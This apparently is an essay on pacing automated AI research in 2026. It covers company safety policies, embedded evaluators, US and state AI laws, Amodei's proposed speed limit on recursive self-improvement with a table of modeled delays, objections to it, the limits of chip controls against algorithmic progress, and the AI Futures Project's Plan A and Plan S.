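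A company can also rewrite its own policy, though revisions don't always weaken the rules. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as Anthropic's admission to investors that it will lose to its rivals unless AI learns to build AI. He also counts about $800 billion of commitments to pay for computing power. A company that has promised to buy that much computing power would find it very expensive to leave it idle.

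### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can tell the public or a government what a company would rather not say. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them.

METR's earlier assessment shows how much redactions can matter, because Anthropic had METR leave out most of its best evidence. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the omissions made the assessment harder to check but argued that publishing the details could help other laboratories go faster.

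This difficulty would remain even if Anthropic were completely honest, because the best evidence that research has sped up includes the methods that sped it up. If evaluators publish the evidence, rivals may copy the methods, and AI as a whole will advance faster. If they don't publish it, the public has to trust the evaluators.

Governments could avoid some of this by reading the evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report and whatever else the company knows. But legislators would learn only what had happened up to the date of the subpoena, and METR's assessment took eleven weeks. If a company produced a much better model every month, a review that long would describe a model nearly three generations old by the time it was finished. Evaluators who stay inside the company can work faster, but under present arrangements they can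 only report what they find and have no power to stop a training run.

### What the law reaches

The US government has shown that it can act quickly against a model already on the market. According to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis of what it calls a de facto licensing system, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order in June also set up a voluntary framework that lets the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release.

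But a company can use a model to speed up research without releasing it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. A check 30 days before release would not apply to a model that a company used for a year and never released.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers the risks of using models internally, and must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks. The law also protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious safety incidents. A similar law in New York, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline, according to The Paypers. Neither law counts faster research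 as a safety incident, so a company would not have to file an incident report if its progress doubled in speed without an accident.

The penalties are also small. New York's fines for a first violation are at most $1 million, which is less than a thousandth of one per cent of the $131 billion Anthropic has on hand by Mowshowitz's count. Illinois has the first state law to require yearly independent audits, but the requirement does not begin until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The AI Futures Project forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably exist by then.

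The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, covers more of what happens inside those companies. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor with wide enough access could see models that a company never releases. However, the commitments are voluntary, and the measures due by these deadlines do not limit how fast a company's research may go.

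The public may have learned more about the pace of AI research through securities law than through any AI law. Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors, and it rewrote one paragraph twice in about two weeks as its view changed. But companies make these disclosures only if they want to sell shares, and people who learn of an acceleration this way still have no means of limiting it.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's speed limit

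On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement whose only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that these tools were for use if a slowdown became necessary. The signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

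The statement later gathered more than 1,300 signatures. According to SmarterX, the signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, saying that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives the main reason for acting early, which is that companies and governments will be unable to coordinate in a crisis if they have not prepared for it.

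In September Amodei went further and called for companies to slow down. Other major developers backed him, but policymakers' reactions were mixed (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. The newest idea is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that developed a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version.

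The growth model from the case for an explosion roughly shows what such a wait could achieve. In the earlier example, where r was about 1.4, the first doubling of software efficiency took three months and each later doubling took 0.81 times as long as the one before. Suppose that each doubling counts as a much stronger model, and that during the wait the company keeps working with the strongest model it is already allowed to use.

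| Wait before a new model can do research | Months to improve 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | Months to improve a million-fold (20 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 16 |
| 14 days | 16 | 20 |
| 60 days | 22 | 30 |
| 90 days | 26 | 36 |

The 14-day wait makes little difference at first, because each round of research takes much longer than two weeks. A 90-day wait nearly doubles the time to the first thousandfold improvement. It makes an even bigger difference later, when ten more doublings take about ten months instead of under two, though progress still speeds up.

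These figures assume that nobody gets around the rule, but the words "much stronger" would let a company do so. It could build a series of models, each 10% better than the last, and use each one immediately. After about seven steps it would have doubled its efficiency without waiting. Legislators could close this gap by requiring each new model to be compared with the last one that completed its wait, though they would still need a measure of strength that developers could not game.

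### Objections to slowing down

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was using regulation to protect itself from competition. Large companies can afford auditors and resident evaluators more easily than small ones can, and the leading company would help write the rules. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic.

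An earlier draft bill from Anthropic, which leaked in the autumn, lends the charge some support because it would have overridden a lot of state law. Mowshowitz, who wants stronger regulation, thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). Federal law would be harder to criticize on these grounds if it set a minimum that states could exceed, which is how Parekh describes the approach now under discussion.

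The speed limit looks less like regulatory capture than the rest of the plan does. It would most hold back whichever company had the strongest model, since that company would gain the most from using it immediately. A start-up with a few hundred chips and no frontier model would never have to wait. The charge of regulatory capture is more convincing against expensive paperwork that applies to everyone.

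Another objection is that careful developers would slow down while careless ones caught up. Amodei accepts a version of this and thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In the example above, the 90-day wait adds about a year to the first thousandfold improvement, so a rival that started a year later and ignored the rule would reach that improvement at about the same time.

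Amodei's reply is that the United States should widen its lead over China and then give up some of it to slow down. It would keep its export controls on advanced chips while seeking a safety agreement with China. The two countries have already set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This plan could work while American companies are well ahead and their rivals are short of chips, but not if the delay were longer than the lead. Nvidia, which sells most of those chips, has opposed Amodei on China all year, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued his case to Congress in early December.

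### Why algorithms are harder to control than chips

Chips are among the easiest parts of AI to control. A few companies make the most advanced ones, large data centres use as much electricity as a town, and inspectors can count the machines inside. An algorithm has none of these properties. Lion, an update rule for training neural networks, is three lines long, so an employee could memorise it and take it to another company. Once a rival knows a better algorithm, nobody can take it back, and the rival can get more work out of its existing chips.

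A limit on chips therefore weakens with time. Suppose countries agreed that nobody could train a model with more than a hundredth of the computing power used to train today's best model. If software efficiency kept improving tenfold a year, developers could match that model within the limit after two years. At threefold a year, they would need a little over four years.

That may be too pessimistic, because companies achieved those rates while buying more chips every year. Forethought calculated that training runs of a fixed size became 155 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025, or about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the same limit would last more than seven years. If computing power is the bottleneck in research, a limit on chips would also slow the search for better algorithms, which would make it more effective than it looks.

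Inspectors would find a search for better algorithms much harder to detect than a large training run. The project that discovered Lion used about 3,000 chip-days, equivalent to running 100 chips for a month. OpenAI's 2026 algorithms for the Fourier transform came from a model reasoning about mathematics, which uses the same chips and software as answering customers' questions. Inspectors would have to look at the agents' work to tell whether those in a busy data centre were writing spreadsheets or redesigning the Transformer.

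But developers still need large runs to find out which ideas work at scale. A secret group with a few hundred chips could collect a hundred promising ideas and have little idea which of them would. Limits on large runs would slow this last stage of research even if nobody could police the small experiments that come first. This protection would disappear if someone found a small test that reliably predicted the results of large runs.

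Amodei's speed limit has a related weakness. It applies to stronger models, but a better algorithm can also let a company run twice as many copies of the model it already has. That would add to the company's research effort without creating a new model for the speed limit to delay. A law could partly address this by capping how much computing power each company uses for automated research, and evaluators could check the company's records. The cap would have to fall as efficiency improved.

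### A verified pause and Plan A

Anthropic's two conditions for slowing down or pausing are that the other leading developers do so too and that everyone can verify it. If "leading developers" includes Chinese companies, American law cannot satisfy the first condition, and any pause will need China's agreement. How hard the second is to meet depends on what people have to verify. Inspectors with access to data centres might be able to confirm that nobody was doing a giant training run, but not that nobody was working on algorithms.

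Verification may not need to be perfect. A company or country that stops mainly needs to know that it would discover cheating before the cheater gained a dangerous lead. A secret project with a hundredth of the chips would need a long time to gain that lead if it still had to test its ideas in large runs, but perhaps only months if software alone could cause an explosion. How good the inspectors must be therefore depends on r and on how much computing power limits progress, both of which are uncertain.

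Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop, whatever its rivals did, if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders cannot know in advance what evidence would persuade him. The company's founders would have the main say if, as Mowshowitz expects, their special share keeps them largely in charge indefinitely.

The most detailed plan for a longer slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). It describes a world in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments jointly delay it until 2040. The group calls this Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a forecast, and describes it as the least bad plan it knows of. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the reasoning is that people cannot prevent superintelligence for ever, but can slow it down until the world is ready.

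*AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes a plan built around a treaty on computing power rather than voluntary promises by companies. A treaty would avoid two weaknesses of thresholds that companies set for themselves, because no company could rewrite the rules alone and none would fall behind by obeying them. Governments would also have physical hardware to inspect.

But a treaty that only froze the number of chips would still let AI advance a very long way in ten years. Software efficiency would improve about 550-fold over the decade at a rate of 1.9-fold a year, and about 59,000-fold at threefold a year. Plan A therefore also restricts dangerous algorithmic research, though enforcing this would involve all the difficulties of detecting such research.

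A more drastic variant, Plan S, would dismantle the supply chain that makes AI chips. Improving algorithms would then stop being a problem for a while, because there would be much less hardware to run them on. Plan S could also make cheating more rewarding. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A, where lawful projects would have far more, but it could lead the world if everyone else had given up their chips.

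Both plans need the United States and China to agree. Daniel Kokotajlo spent much of a long interview in late July discussing how they might, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Plan A assumes the two countries have until about 2030. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since moved their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, which would leave much less time to negotiate a treaty and train its inspectors.
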